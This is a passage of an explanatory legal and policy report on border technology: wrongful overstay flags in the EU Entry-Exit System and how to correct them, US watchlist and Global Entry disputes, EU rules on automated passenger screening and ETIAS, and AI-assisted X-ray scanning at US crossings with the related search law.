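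The cause of the error is unclear, but it was probably the EES. The system was still incomplete, because from 10 March states had to register only half of eligible travellers, according to The Connexion's *EU Entry-Exit System flags 4,000 Schengen overstayers*. Both regulations therefore required officers to check passport stamps as well as electronic records for the first 180 days after the launch on 12 October 2025. O'Gorman was stopped within that period, so if her account is right, the officers ignored evidence that the law required them to consider.

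She may never have been legally banned. The EU's Return Directive requires an entry ban to be in writing, with reasons and information about how to challenge it. But a spoken ban can deter someone from travelling as effectively as a written one, and it leaves no document to appeal against.

O'Gorman's correction took hours, while Moyes had to hire a lawyer. One difference is that O'Gorman had passport stamps, whereas Moyes left Portugal in May, after electronic records had mostly replaced them. Journalists took up both cases, so neither shows how long an ordinary traveller would wait.

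The response to a flag can also depend on which officer sees it. Frommer's reports that Moyes was stopped on arrival in Marseille, but Pasola, whose report Frommer's relies on, writes that officers stopped her on the way home from a five-day trip. If so, France had let her in days earlier despite the same open record. The threatened €10,000 fine is also puzzling, because that is the Spanish maximum, and The Connexion puts the French penalty for overstaying at €198.

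In *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers*, Rowland (2026) collects further complaints from Britons who faced fines and entry bans over incorrect records.

### The Commission's defence

Airlines, airports and the Port of Dover asked the Commission to allow suspensions during the summer season. According to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*, the Commission refused on the grounds that only about 20 of some 1,500 crossing points were in difficulty and that a suspension, even at individual crossing points, could affect the calculation of permitted stays.

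The second reason is a good one, but it also means the Commission understood that suspensions could damage the count while a mechanism for partial suspension was already in use. It should have made sure that states repaired the affected records, such as those with missing exits, before travellers came back.

Brunner, the home affairs commissioner, says the system "works well" and blames delays on short staffing and poor airport infrastructure. Tillmann Keber heads eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the central database. He described the initial rollout as "very smooth and successful at central level". Both may be right about the central system, but exit records go missing at airports and ports.

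The Commission also points to the people whom the system has kept out. On 23 February 2026 one of its officials told members of the European Parliament that the EES had logged about 17 million travellers, 30 million crossings and 16,000 refusals, around a quarter of them for overstaying. The 43,728 refusals by July included 8,739 linked to overstaying and more than 400 of people with counterfeit documents, according to The Connexion's *EES*. The Connexion describes the 110 million behind the July figures as people, but EMN Belgium describes them as entries and exits, which fits the February figures better. (EMN Belgium starts its count in April 2026, apparently by mistake, since the other accounts start in October 2025.)

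None of these figures measures error, because the total does not separate correct refusals from wrong ones. Many errors also never lead to a refusal. O'Gorman was leaving, and people who never return to Europe may not learn that they are on the list. The overstay category in the July figures also includes people whose travel plans would have taken them past the limit, which can happen when every record is correct.

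A small failure rate could produce more false records than there have been refusals for overstaying. If half of the 110 million crossings were exits and officers failed to record a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 of them, 55,000 people would have an open stay, about six times the number refused for exceeding the 90-day limit. Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026) warns that thousands of travellers could be affected, which is plausible.

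Better figures should come from the national data protection authorities. Article 55 of the EES Regulation requires each of them to publish each year how many people asked for a correction and how many corrections were made. These figures will at least measure mistakes, though they will omit people who did not know of the error or gave up.

### Who controls which data

A traveller who complains to "the EU" will probably be sent elsewhere, because the central agency cannot change a crossing record.

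| Body | What it controls | What a traveller can ask of it |
|---|---|---|
| State where the crossing took place | The entry and exit data, through a national authority that it names as controller | Correction and compensation |
| State that refused entry | The refusal record and the written decision | An appeal, and correction if the appeal succeeds |
| Any other state using the EES | Its own data, with power to correct another state's in some cases | To accept a correction request and check it or pass it on |
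| National data protection authority | No travel records, but it can inspect the state's logs | Help with a correction, and investigation of a complaint |
| eu-LISA | The central database, the website and the central logs | Very little about a single crossing, since only national staff may amend it |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | No travel records; it supervises eu-LISA | Investigation of how eu-LISA handles data |

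The British government is not part of this arrangement. In UK Parliament's *EU Countries* (2026), Lord Wood of Anfield answered a question about the system's problems on 24 November. He said this was a matter for the EU and its member states, and that Britain would continue to raise any issues with them.

The AI Act adds little here, because it gives large EU databases a long transition period and the day count is ordinary arithmetic in any case.

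### Rebutting the presumption of overstay

If a record contains no exit by the time the permitted stay runs out, Article 12 of the Borders Code lets the authorities presume the person has overstayed. The traveller then bears the burden of proof, but can rebut the presumption with any credible evidence. The article gives transport tickets and proof of presence outside the area as examples. A boarding pass would be best, but card payments at home or a letter from an employer should also count. If the evidence is credible, officers must enter the missing date and place of exit. If a traveller inside the area fails to convince them, the state may begin proceedings to send the person home.

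The presumption makes sense for people who avoid exit checks, but it is much harder to justify when officers let a queue through unchecked. The traveller then has to disprove an error that the border service could have found in its own files. Article 12 says the authorities "may" presume an overstay, so they are not required to. A border service could record the hours when each crossing point suspended its checks, share that record with the other states, and drop the presumption for anyone whose ticket falls within those hours.

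Official advice differs on when to challenge a false record. The British Foreign Office tells travellers to bring evidence and ask for a correction when they next cross the border. The Commission says they can complain to the data protection authority of the country concerned. Travelling for Business rightly prefers the Commission's approach, because a traveller who waits until the next trip risks losing that trip.

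### Correcting the record

A traveller can send a correction request to any state that uses the EES, and under Article 52 of the EES Regulation that state or the one responsible for the data must reply within 45 days. If the state that receives the request did not enter the data, it has 30 days to check them. If it cannot check them alone, it must contact the responsible state within seven days, and that state then has 30 days to check them. A request about an exit from Portugal avoids this referral if it is sent to the Portuguese authorities.

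Officers can act without a formal request. If a traveller in Marseille shows a boarding pass for a flight out of Lisbon, France has evidence that Portugal's record is incomplete. Article 35 then requires France to check and correct the data if it can do so without consulting Portugal. Telling a traveller with good evidence to contact Portugal therefore does not meet this requirement.

The traveller again supplies the evidence, but if the state decides that the record is accurate, it must explain why in writing and say how to challenge the decision. The traveller can go to court or to the competent authority in that state, and can do the same if the state misses its deadline. EU data protection law also requires a controller to be able to show that its data are accurate. A court would have to decide how that duty fits with the presumption of overstay, under which the traveller has to prove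 the state wrong.

Portugal's demand that Moyes supply a lawyer-certified passport copy looks excessive. Article 52 requires only the minimum information needed to identify the requester. Portugal could reply that Article 35 leaves the rules of evidence to national law, but a state that loses an exit record should not make it expensive to correct the error.

Data protection law also lets people ask a controller to restrict the use of their data while it checks a claim that the data are wrong. A traveller with a trip booked should ask for this along with the correction. A state might still refuse, because the right has an exception for important public interests, and border control probably counts as one.

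### Appealing against a refusal

An officer who refuses entry must give the traveller a standard form stating the precise reasons. The state must therefore justify the refusal first, though citing the EES count may be enough. Article 14 of the Borders Code gives everyone refused entry a right to appeal under national law, which also determines who must prove what before the court or tribunal. The form must come with contact details for finding a representative.

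An appeal does not suspend the refusal of entry, so the traveller will normally have to go home while it is pending. Even someone whose appeal is certain to succeed will miss the holiday or business meeting. Evidence presented at the border therefore matters far more than legal arguments made months later.

A wrongful refusal also creates a second false record. If France turns someone away because Portugal failed to record an exit, France is responsible for the refusal record and Portugal for the missing exit. A traveller who wins an appeal is entitled to have France correct its refusal data, which would otherwise stay on file for three years. The traveller should separately check that the Portuguese exit has been filled in. If it hasn't, the next officer will see the same overstay, and it may also come up when the EU's travel-authorisation scheme checks the traveller against the EES.

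### Claiming compensation from the state

Article 45 of the EES Regulation entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by unlawful data processing or any other breach of the regulation. The claimant must prove the harm and link it to the breach. The state then escapes liability only to the extent that it proves it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the harm. Portugal could not meet this test by blaming a crowded terminal, because its officers had a duty to record the exit there.

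The national law of the state being sued governs the claim, so a British traveller might need a Portuguese lawyer to recover the cost of a missed flight. If French officers also turned the traveller away despite good evidence that the record was wrong, each country may blame the other, and the traveller could have to make a separate claim in each.

Other travellers' records may prove that Portugal failed to record the exit. The central logs show which authority entered data and when. If no non-EU passenger on a flight has an exit record, the officers almost certainly let the whole queue through without recording anyone's exit. The traveller cannot search the central logs, but the Portuguese data protection authority can demand access to Portugal's own logs when it investigates a complaint.

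## Risk scores and watchlists that select travellers

Travellers whom American border software selects for questioning usually do not learn which record or rule led to the selection, so they cannot tell what to disprove, whereas travellers whom the EES wrongly flags at least know the accusation.

### How the Automated Targeting System works

CBP uses the Automated Targeting System (ATS) to decide which travellers and cargo need a closer look. Before a flight arrives, airlines send CBP bookings and passenger lists, which include names, routes and payment details. According to EPIC's complaint, which cites Homeland Security's privacy documents, ATS also takes in records from more than a dozen federal systems. It also uses data from commercial brokers, such as number plate sightings.

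The software checks each traveller against the terrorist watchlist, warrants and "lookout" records, which officers create about people they find suspicious. It also applies rules that analysts have written from past investigations. A hypothetical rule might flag anyone who paid cash for a one-way ticket on a smuggling route the day before the flight. According to its privacy documents, CBP gives cargo a numerical risk score but does not score travellers, and only checks whether they match a list or rule. The difference matters little to travellers, because a match can send them to secondary inspection just as a high score could.

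Officers can also search ATS by face. They upload a photograph, and the software compares it with passport pictures and with galleries that officers have compiled from lookout records. The uploaded photograph stays available for later galleries, so a picture that one agent uploaded on suspicion can be included in other agents' searches.

CBP staff review matches, usually before the plane lands, and mark some travellers for secondary inspection. The officer at the desk sees the instruction but may know little about the reasons. If the software has matched a traveller to someone else with a similar name, a passport and a few questions can clear up the mistake. If the record is about the right person but is false or unjustified, the passport only confirms the match. The same thing can then happen on every trip for years. Homeland Security typically keeps ATS records for 15 years, investigative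 intelligence for up to 30, and watchlist matches for 75.

ATS can also affect people who are not travelling. CBP uses it to vet members of its trusted-traveller programmes, such as Global Entry, which gives pre-approved travellers a faster check on arrival. CBP repeats the vetting even when a member has no trip planned. Members who have not been charged or convicted can still lose their status if they are under investigation or fail to satisfy CBP that they are low-risk.

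### Nicole Cleland and the lost Global Entry

On 10 January 2026 Nicole Cleland, a 56-year-old from Richfield, Minnesota, was driving behind cars she believed belonged to immigration agents. According to the complaint, the cars stopped and a Border Patrol agent walked up to her, addressed her by name and said he had "facial recognition" and a working body camera. He accused her of impeding his work and threatened to arrest her if she did it again. Three days later Homeland Security told her by email, without giving a reason, that it had revoked her Global Entry and her access to faster airport security.

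The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1362* lists Mobile Fortify, the agents' face-scanning app, as allegedly involved. The agent's remark supports the allegation, but he could also have found her name by looking up her number plate.

Cleland sued in July 2026 with EPIC and two other women. Agents photographed Jacquelyn Ivey's face, number plate and driving licence in a car park in Charlotte, North Carolina, in November 2025, and CBP revoked her Global Entry ten days later. Agents boxed in Anna Walker's car in San Diego on 1 April 2026 and pointed a phone at her face, and she lost her Global Entry status five days later. CBP's ombudsman overturned Ivey's revocation 13 days after HuffPost wrote about her, and CBP reinstated Walker the day after a reporter asked about her case. According to the complaint, Cleland was still without Global Entry in July.

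The plaintiffs allege that Homeland Security secretly adopted a policy of recording protesters and observers. They argue that the policy violates the First Amendment and the Privacy Act, which requires agencies to announce what records they keep and why. The public notice for ATS, last revised in 2012, describes travellers, crews and importers but does not mention citizens who watch arrests in their neighbourhoods.

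How much the timing proves depends on how many members agents photographed, which is not in the complaint. If CBP revokes 1% of memberships a year for ordinary reasons, the chance that a particular member loses hers within ten days of meeting an agent is 0.01 × 10/365, or about 1 in 3,650. Among 10,000 photographed members, about three would lose their status that quickly by coincidence. Among 500, even one such case would be surprising. The plaintiffs could ask for the real figures in discovery. The reinstatements after press attention also support their case, since CBP is unlikely to have reversed itself overnight if it had a strong reason to distrust Walker.

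The case is before Judge Anthony Battaglia in San Diego. In July 2026, Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, listed it as active, and the firm's timeline of the case showed only the complaint.

### The record on Carlyn Williams

A lawsuit in Maine has produced better evidence of how an agent's note can reach a border officer's screen. *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports a couple's account of events in January 2026. Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist, was driving to work in Portland in the car of their spouse, Carlyn Williams, and stopped for a few minutes to watch immigration agents. Hours later, a man who said he was from Homeland Security called Williams and told her that people who did such things were "getting added to a domestic terrorist watch list".

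In March they drove back from a trip to Quebec, this time in Pantos's car. A CBP officer took them aside and kept their phones and keys for about an hour. One of his first questions was whether Williams had the registration for her own car, which they were not driving. Williams says he was looking at a screen and seemed to be checking her answers against it.

Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October, attributes the detention at the border to a record in an investigative database. The agent who made the call, identified in court papers as J.C., had classified Williams there under a label that is redacted in the public version. A number plate identifies a vehicle's owner but not its driver, and Williams had only owned the car. If the plaintiffs are right, the record was therefore on the wrong spouse even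 by the agent's own standards.

The government has denied that any of this was policy. Its lawyers wrote in a March brief that officers who threatened observers with a database had acted "contrary to DHS policy", and that agents in Maine had since received a reminder. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the department emailed the policy to ICE's Boston office only hours before filing that email with the court. The lawyers also said a search had found no records on the two original plaintiffs, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan.

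In April, Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, wrote to members of Congress that ICE had no database of protesting citizens, and that Homeland Security had no "separate, standalone database" of people whom officers had encountered but not arrested. He added that officers treat information from such encounters as an official government record. Scarlet Kim of the American Civil Liberties Union told Joffe-Block that this does not rule out storing the same information in existing systems. An agency does not need a separate list of protesters if it can add lookout records to a system that border officers already search.

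Judge John Woodcock refused emergency relief on 23 March. He found no evidence that the agents had followed a policy set by the department's leaders, that a protester database existed, or that anyone had entered the plaintiffs in one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection*. He also thought the plaintiffs had not shown that the threats were likely to happen again, because ICE had disavowed them. Pantos and Williams joined the case in April.

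In their October motion, the plaintiffs try to fill these gaps with sworn testimony. A witness speaking for the department testified that agents who lead observers to the observers' own homes are acting within their authority, and that threatening to label someone a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique. This testimony is hard to reconcile with the March brief. The plaintiffs want the court to order Williams's records archived and bar agents from restoring the label without an independent, lawful basis. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists filings up to 16 October but no ruling on the injunction or the government's motion to dismiss.

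### What a redress inquiry can settle

A traveller who is repeatedly sent to secondary inspection can apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). The applicant describes what happened and when in an online form and attaches a copy of a passport or other identity document. DHS TRIP assigns a redress number and sends the case to whichever agency holds the relevant records, which may be CBP, the airport security agency or the State Department. A possible watchlist match also goes to the FBI-run centre that keeps the terrorist watchlist. The agencies compare the applicant's details with their records and correct what they consider wrong. DHS TRIP then sends a letter to close the case.

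The programme suits people whom the software has confused with someone on the list. They can enter their redress number when they book a flight, and the airport security agency's software uses it to tell them apart from that person. According to government figures from different years, 98 or 99% of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist.

That figure describes who applies. It does not show whether the stops ended, or how many of the remaining 1 or 2% got off the list. Someone like Williams would probably count among the 98%, since a lookout record written by an immigration agent does not put a person on the terrorist watchlist.

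The closing letter normally neither confirms nor denies that the person is on a list. An applicant who has had no trouble since cannot tell whether the agency corrected a mistake or just didn't stop them on the last trip. The main exception concerns the No Fly List, which names people airlines may not carry. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that the procedure for challenging a listing violated due process because it gave people neither the reasons nor a real chance to answer. As a result, citizens and permanent residents who cannot board because of that list can now learn that they are on it and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. The exception does not cover other foreigners, or people whose listing only subjects them to extra searches.

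### Why removal need not end a lawsuit

An agency sued over a watchlist entry can take the person off the list and ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, meaning nothing remains to decide. *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) limits this tactic. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, was on a business trip to Sudan when FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly List. They questioned him about his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and offered to help take him off the list if he became an informant. He refused. He alleges that authorities in the United Arab Emirates later held him for 106 days at the FBI's request.

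Fikre sued in 2013, and the government removed him from the list in 2016. An official later declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end the case, because a defendant who stops the disputed conduct after being sued must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to resume. The declaration did not explain why Fikre had been listed, so he could not know whether attending the same mosque or refusing another FBI request would put him back. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was unlawful.

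If the government deleted Williams's record tomorrow, *Fikre* would help her keep her case from being dismissed as moot. Her lawyers are already seeking an order, which Fikre lacked, that would bar the government from restoring the label for the same reason. *Fikre* helps Ivey and Walker less because CBP reinstated them before they sued, so they must show that they had a continuing injury or faced a real threat of another one when they filed. Their best argument is that CBP has never told them whether it deleted the records behind the revocations.

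### What the EU court requires of passenger screening

EU law gives travellers more grounds for a challenge. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a directive that requires airlines to send booking data to a special unit in each member state. The units compare the data with databases and with criteria designed to identify terrorists and serious criminals whom nobody yet suspects. A Belgian human rights league had challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The court upheld the directive only on a narrow reading, which includes several conditions for automated screening.

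The court interpreted the term "pre-determined" criteria in the directive as excluding self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI may make it impossible to understand why a program flagged a particular passenger, which would deprive that passenger of an effective remedy.

Lawyers can disagree about how much this forbids. Suppose engineers train a model on past cases, freeze it, and have officials approve it before use. Its criteria no longer change, so it may satisfy the first part of the reasoning. But if nobody can explain why it flagged a particular traveller, the concern about remedies applies as strongly as it would to a model that was still learning. The better reading is therefore that a frozen model is acceptable only if someone can explain its individual results.

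The criteria must also target people only when there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. They must not put any protected group at a particular disadvantage, even if their wording is neutral. A person must then review every match individually. The court justified this with figures from 2018 and 2019, when human reviewers rejected at least five out of six of the people whom the automated checks had identified. At most 17% of the matches were therefore right, close to the 15% at the invented port. Member states must give reviewers clear, objective standards, and authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the machine's.

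The court ruled that while the authorities are still handling a case, they need not reveal the criteria, but the traveller must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to challenge the decision in court. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The traveller must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

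### The screening rules of ETIAS

ETIAS is a travel authorisation that the EU plans to introduce in the last quarter of 2026 for visitors who need no visa. Travellers may still come without one for at least the first six months, so nobody needs one in December 2026.

Applicants will fill in an online form with their personal details, education and occupation. Software will compare the answers with EU databases, a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or serious crime, and screening rules for security, illegal immigration or epidemic risks. If nothing matches, the system will issue the authorisation automatically. If there is a match, staff of the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, will check that it is real and pass the file to a national unit, which will decide.

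The 2022 judgment concerns a different law, but the court derived most of its conditions from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ETIAS must respect too.

| Condition in the judgment | What the ETIAS Regulation provides | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No system that rewrites its own criteria | The Central Unit sets, tests and revises the risk indicators | Staff might approve indicators that a model proposed and that they do not understand |
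| Criteria that point to reasonable suspicion | Indicators combine age range, sex, nationality, residence, education and occupation | These facts describe groups and say nothing about conduct |
| No disadvantage for protected groups | Indicators may not rest solely on sex or age, or on information revealing race, religion or political opinions | Nationality and city together can stand in for ethnic origin |
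| Human review of every match | A national unit must assess each case individually and may not refuse automatically | The normal time limit is 96 hours, and the official knows that the system has flagged the applicant |
| A person who can understand and contest the result | A refusal must state its legal ground, and the applicant can appeal in the country that refused | "Security risk" is a legal ground but does not tell the applicant which indicator matched |

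ETIAS looks safest on self-learning and human review, where the regulation is explicit. Reasonable suspicion is a much harder test. No combination of age, schooling and home town gives reasonable grounds to suspect a particular person of anything. The EU could answer that a match only leads an official to read the file, and that preventing overstays requires less certainty than a criminal investigation. This argument might persuade the court if officials refused people only on evidence from outside the screening rules. Publishing a rule that requires such evidence would make the system much easier to defend.

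Errors in other systems also affect the indicators. The regulation requires the Commission to define the risks partly from EES statistics on groups with abnormal rates of overstaying. If 1 in 1,000 travellers in some group overstays, and officers fail to record the exits of another 2 in 1,000, the recorded rate is three times the true one. British holidaymakers could look like a risk because exit checks are badly run at the airports they use. A national judge who found this out could overturn one refusal, but Frontex's unit would still control the indicator.

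### Whether the criteria need to stay secret

Agencies keep criteria secret because people who know them can avoid them. This argument is reasonable for facts a traveller can easily change. A smuggler who learned that cash payments raise suspicion would use a card, and an ETIAS applicant could invent a different occupation. The argument is weaker for nationality, which the passport shows. The ease of changing the other facts is also a reason not to rely on them, since a determined criminal may guess which answers to avoid while an honest applicant answers truthfully and gets flagged.

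Secrecy about the reasons in an individual case is harder to defend, because it can hide plain mistakes. When Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to fly from San Francisco in January 2005, police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An FBI agent had misread the instructions on a form and put her on the No Fly List by ticking the wrong boxes. Telling her about the form in 2005 would not have helped any terrorist, but the government fought her lawsuit for years, partly by invoking state secrets, before a judge ruled for her in 2014.

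Courts have accepted several ways to keep information secret while still giving the person some protection. In *ZZ* (C-300/11, 2013), the EU Court of Justice let a state withhold evidence from a man it had refused to admit on security grounds, but required it to tell him at least the essence of those grounds. British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person but normally cannot discuss it with them. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (C-225/19 and C-226/19, 2020), the EU court held that a country refusing a visa because another member state objects must name that state and the specific ground, with the essence of the reasons where appropriate. The same rule would suit ETIAS, where the national unit that refuses may be relying on another country's watchlist entry.

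In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a US federal appeals court upheld the revised No Fly procedure as the government had applied it to the plaintiffs, although they had no live hearing and did not see all the evidence or all the reasons. They did have a decision to challenge, whereas a traveller whom CBP sends to secondary inspection on every trip, and lets through each time, normally receives no written decision.

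## AI scanners and customs searches

Many of the shipments that CBP's Automated Targeting System selects go through an X-ray machine. Mistakes at this point can do physical damage, because officers who see something odd in the image may unload a lorry, take a car apart or drill into a trailer.

### What the image shows

Most vehicle scanners work by transmission. A beam of X-rays crosses the vehicle to a detector on the far side, and whatever stands in between absorbs part of it. For one material and one beam energy, the share of the beam that gets through is

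*I* / *I*₀ = e^(−*μx*)

where *x* is the thickness of the material and *μ* measures how strongly it absorbs the rays. When several objects stand in line, their values of *μx* add up, and the detector records only the effect of the total. A deep stack of floor tiles can therefore cast the same shadow as a thinner block of something denser. A picture from a second angle or at a second energy helps to tell them apart. Gamma-ray scanners follow the same principle with a radioactive source, while backscatter scanners record the rays that bounce back.

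The Government Accountability Office's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) compares types of X-ray scanners. Low-energy scanners penetrate about 4 inches of steel, and people can stay in the car. High-energy scanners penetrate 11 to 13 inches, but the driver generally has to get out first. Backscatter scanners show drugs and explosives more clearly but cannot penetrate thick or dense objects.

These large machines show shapes and densities but do not identify drugs. An officer looks for an *anomaly*, something that does not fit the vehicle or its declared load. An anomaly can be a welded repair or a parcel of fentanyl.

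### From the portal to the drill

CBP used to keep its large scanners mostly in secondary inspection, for vehicles that an officer already found suspicious. Since 2020 it has been installing drive-through portals ahead of the inspection booth. The image goes to a command centre, where an officer reviews it and tells the officer at the booth whether to refer the vehicle to secondary inspection. There, officers try to locate the anomaly with dogs, flexible cameras and handheld density meters. If they still suspect something, they may empty the vehicle, dismantle parts of it or drill into it. They can also question and search the driver. Drivers may avoid the portal by taking an opt-out lane, but port officials then decide how to inspect them.

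For years, CBP has wanted software to do part of the image review. FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border* describes a pilot, planned for 2023 and 2024, in which developers would receive about a million images of cars and lorries. One early task was to tell whether a trailer was empty. But the software was still not in use in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025). Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026) reports that in April 2026 CBP was again asking companies what they could offer. MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis* adds that CBP is interested in software that highlights parts of an image and assigns a risk score.

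| Step | Practice at CBP | What CBP wants from software |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to scan | The targeting system flags shipments before arrival; portals scan everyone who does not opt out | No change announced |
| Reading the image | An officer looks for anomalies | Highlight suspicious areas, score the risk and put some images first |
| Checking the load against the manifest | An officer compares them | Report mismatches |
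| Referring, unloading, dismantling, drilling | Officers decide | No change announced |

(Small tools are a little ahead. GAO notes that newer handheld X-ray imagers contain an algorithm that detects lead.)

CBP promises to keep a human in the loop, but Sabatino (2026) also told Congress on its behalf, in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, that AI would "reduce manual image analysis". If officers stop looking at images with low scores, they will review only the vehicles the software flags.

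India's customs service already uses AI to analyse X-ray images of cargo. *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes four models. One checks whether a load is as uniform as its description implies, one identifies likely products, one locates objects, and one estimates whether the weight fits the declared goods. Officers see the models' results while they study the image, then mark it "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The system has helped officers find firecrackers declared as miscellaneous items and cigarettes behind air fresheners. It would be safer for officers to record their own verdict before seeing the software's results, because a highlighted area is hard to ignore.

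### What the auditors found

A 2021 law required CBP to plan for scanning every vehicle and freight train at land crossings by 2027, but CBP is far behind. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that CBP scanned 8% of passenger vehicles and 27% of commercial vehicles on the Mexican border in fiscal year 2024, up from 2% and 16% four years earlier. By February 2025, 52 of 153 planned systems were fully operational, and CBP did not expect to finish the rest until December 2029. Its plans left out nine crossings that carry 38% of the passenger vehicles on the Mexican border, including the two busiest, San Ysidro and Otay Mesa.

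Installed machines often stood idle because ports lacked staff to read the images or the equipment had failed. Just over half of the large scanners met CBP's target of 95% availability. An earlier inspector general's review found that 166 of 361 scanners on the Mexican border had been out of order at some point between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, some for up to 344 days, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*.

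GAO also found that CBP could not say whether the programme was working. In 2015 CBP had set three key measures: availability, inspection of all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and cargo, and "100 percent inspection" of targeted goods. It had never clearly defined the last two, and the officials now in charge told GAO they did not know what their predecessors had meant.

The Department of Homeland Security accepted both of GAO's recommendations. To address the missing crossings, CBP is testing a way to stop scanners from interfering with radiation detectors and intends to update its plans by September 2028. It also replaced the two undefined measures with average downtime and average time between failures. GAO reviewed that change in June 2026 and now lists the recommendation on measures as implemented.

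This seems too generous, because CBP's key measures now all concern whether a machine is switched on. A scanner could meet all of them while flagging the wrong lorry every time.

### What seizure counts leave out

CBP usually defends its scanners by citing what they find. Sabatino reported more than 17 million scans in fiscal year 2025, which led to 110,000 pounds of narcotics, about $2.2 million in undeclared cash and 66 hidden passengers. Those totals do not show how many vehicles officers opened to make these finds. The Congressional Research Service points out that the data also do not separate the scanners' contribution from that of dogs or informants.

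According to GAO, scans by the new portals led officers to refer almost 28,000 passenger vehicles and more than 15,000 commercial ones to secondary inspection in fiscal year 2024. The portals contributed to 48 seizures from passenger vehicles and 34 from commercial ones between May 2024 and May 2025. That is roughly one seizure for every 500 referrals, though the two periods only partly overlap.

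The two periods only partly overlap, so the ratio could be quite inaccurate. Some referrals probably ended after a one-minute check by a dog, and officers may have found minor violations that do not appear as seizures. But even if successful referrals were ten times as common, about 98% would have found nothing. The base rate is low because portals scan everyone in the lane. CBP aimed to scan 40% of passenger vehicles on the Mexican border by the end of fiscal year 2026. If referrals rose in proportion to scanning, they would increase from 28,000 to 140,000 a year.

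To show how often searches burden innocent people, CBP would have to count the vehicles flagged by software and those flagged by officers, and record how far each search went and what it found. It should publish the results separately for unloading, dismantling and drilling, because looking at an image and finding nothing harms the driver far less than drilling a hole in the trailer. Officers would also have to search a random sample of unflagged vehicles to estimate how much the system misses. Indian Customs uses the right basic measure, a "hit rate", which is the share of the models' predictions that lead to an irregularity. Utpat and colleagues write that the rate has risen but give no figure.

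Congress has not pressed for these numbers either. In June, Senator Hassan of New Hampshire asked CBP for its scanning rates and the share of drug seizures that involved a scanner, but not for the number of searches that found nothing (Hassan, 2026).

### Searches that need no reason

The border search exception makes such numbers hard to obtain in court. The Supreme Court treats routine border searches as reasonable under the Fourth Amendment because of where they happen, so officers may open a boot or a suitcase without a reason.

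*United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004) extends this to taking a car apart. At Otay Mesa, an inspector tapped the fuel tank of Manuel Flores-Montano's car and thought it sounded solid. A mechanic removed the tank, and officers found 37 kilograms of marijuana inside. The government chose not to argue that it had had reasonable suspicion, so the Court had to decide whether it needed any, and unanimously held that it did not. The justices reasoned that people have little privacy interest in a fuel tank and that a mechanic can put one back without harming the car. The opinion also mentions 348 tank searches in one year that found nothing, after which the drivers continued on their way. The Court took this as evidence that the procedure was harmless, but the figure is also a rare official count of innocent people whose cars the government had taken apart.

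US customs officers need reasonable suspicion to hold a traveller suspected of smuggling drugs inside the body for longer than a routine search. The Supreme Court set this rule in *United States v. Montoya de Hernandez* (1985). Rosa Montoya de Hernandez had flown from Bogotá to Los Angeles in 1983 with $5,000 in cash, no hotel booking and a record of short trips. Officers suspected that she had swallowed drugs and held her for almost 16 hours before they sought a court order. She had 88 balloons of cocaine in her body. The Court upheld the detention but did not decide what level of suspicion officers need for strip searches and compulsory X-rays of the body.

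### Where an alert could matter

Customs officers may remove a vehicle's fuel tank without any suspicion, so a software alert makes no legal difference to an ordinary vehicle search, even if the algorithm behind it is bad. In practice, though, alerts determine which drivers have their tanks removed.

Drilling is a more promising ground for a challenge. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Flores-Montano* whether drilling needs suspicion, and appeals courts have differed. In *United States v. Rivas* (1998), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, required reasonable suspicion to drill into a trailer's frame, and held that a dog's show of interest, short of a full alert, was not enough. In *United States v. Chaudhry* (2005), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Arizona, allowed officers to drill one small hole in a pickup without reasonable suspicion. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule,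 a low risk score from the software might be equivalent to the dog's show of interest. A judge would need to know how often such scores had led to contraband, and one find in 500 would be a poor basis for drilling. An independent sign from a density meter would considerably strengthen the case for drilling.

An alert could also matter if officers wanted to hold or strip-search the driver. But the driver may have collected the trailer already sealed an hour earlier, so officers should need something beyond an anomaly in the scan that connects the driver with the hidden object. The law is also different inland. CBP uses large scanners at some Border Patrol checkpoints, where *United States v. Ortiz* (1975) requires consent or probable cause to search a car. An alert there might be the only legal basis for opening the vehicle, so a defence lawyer would have good reason to demand the alert system's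 error rate.

### Who pays for the damage

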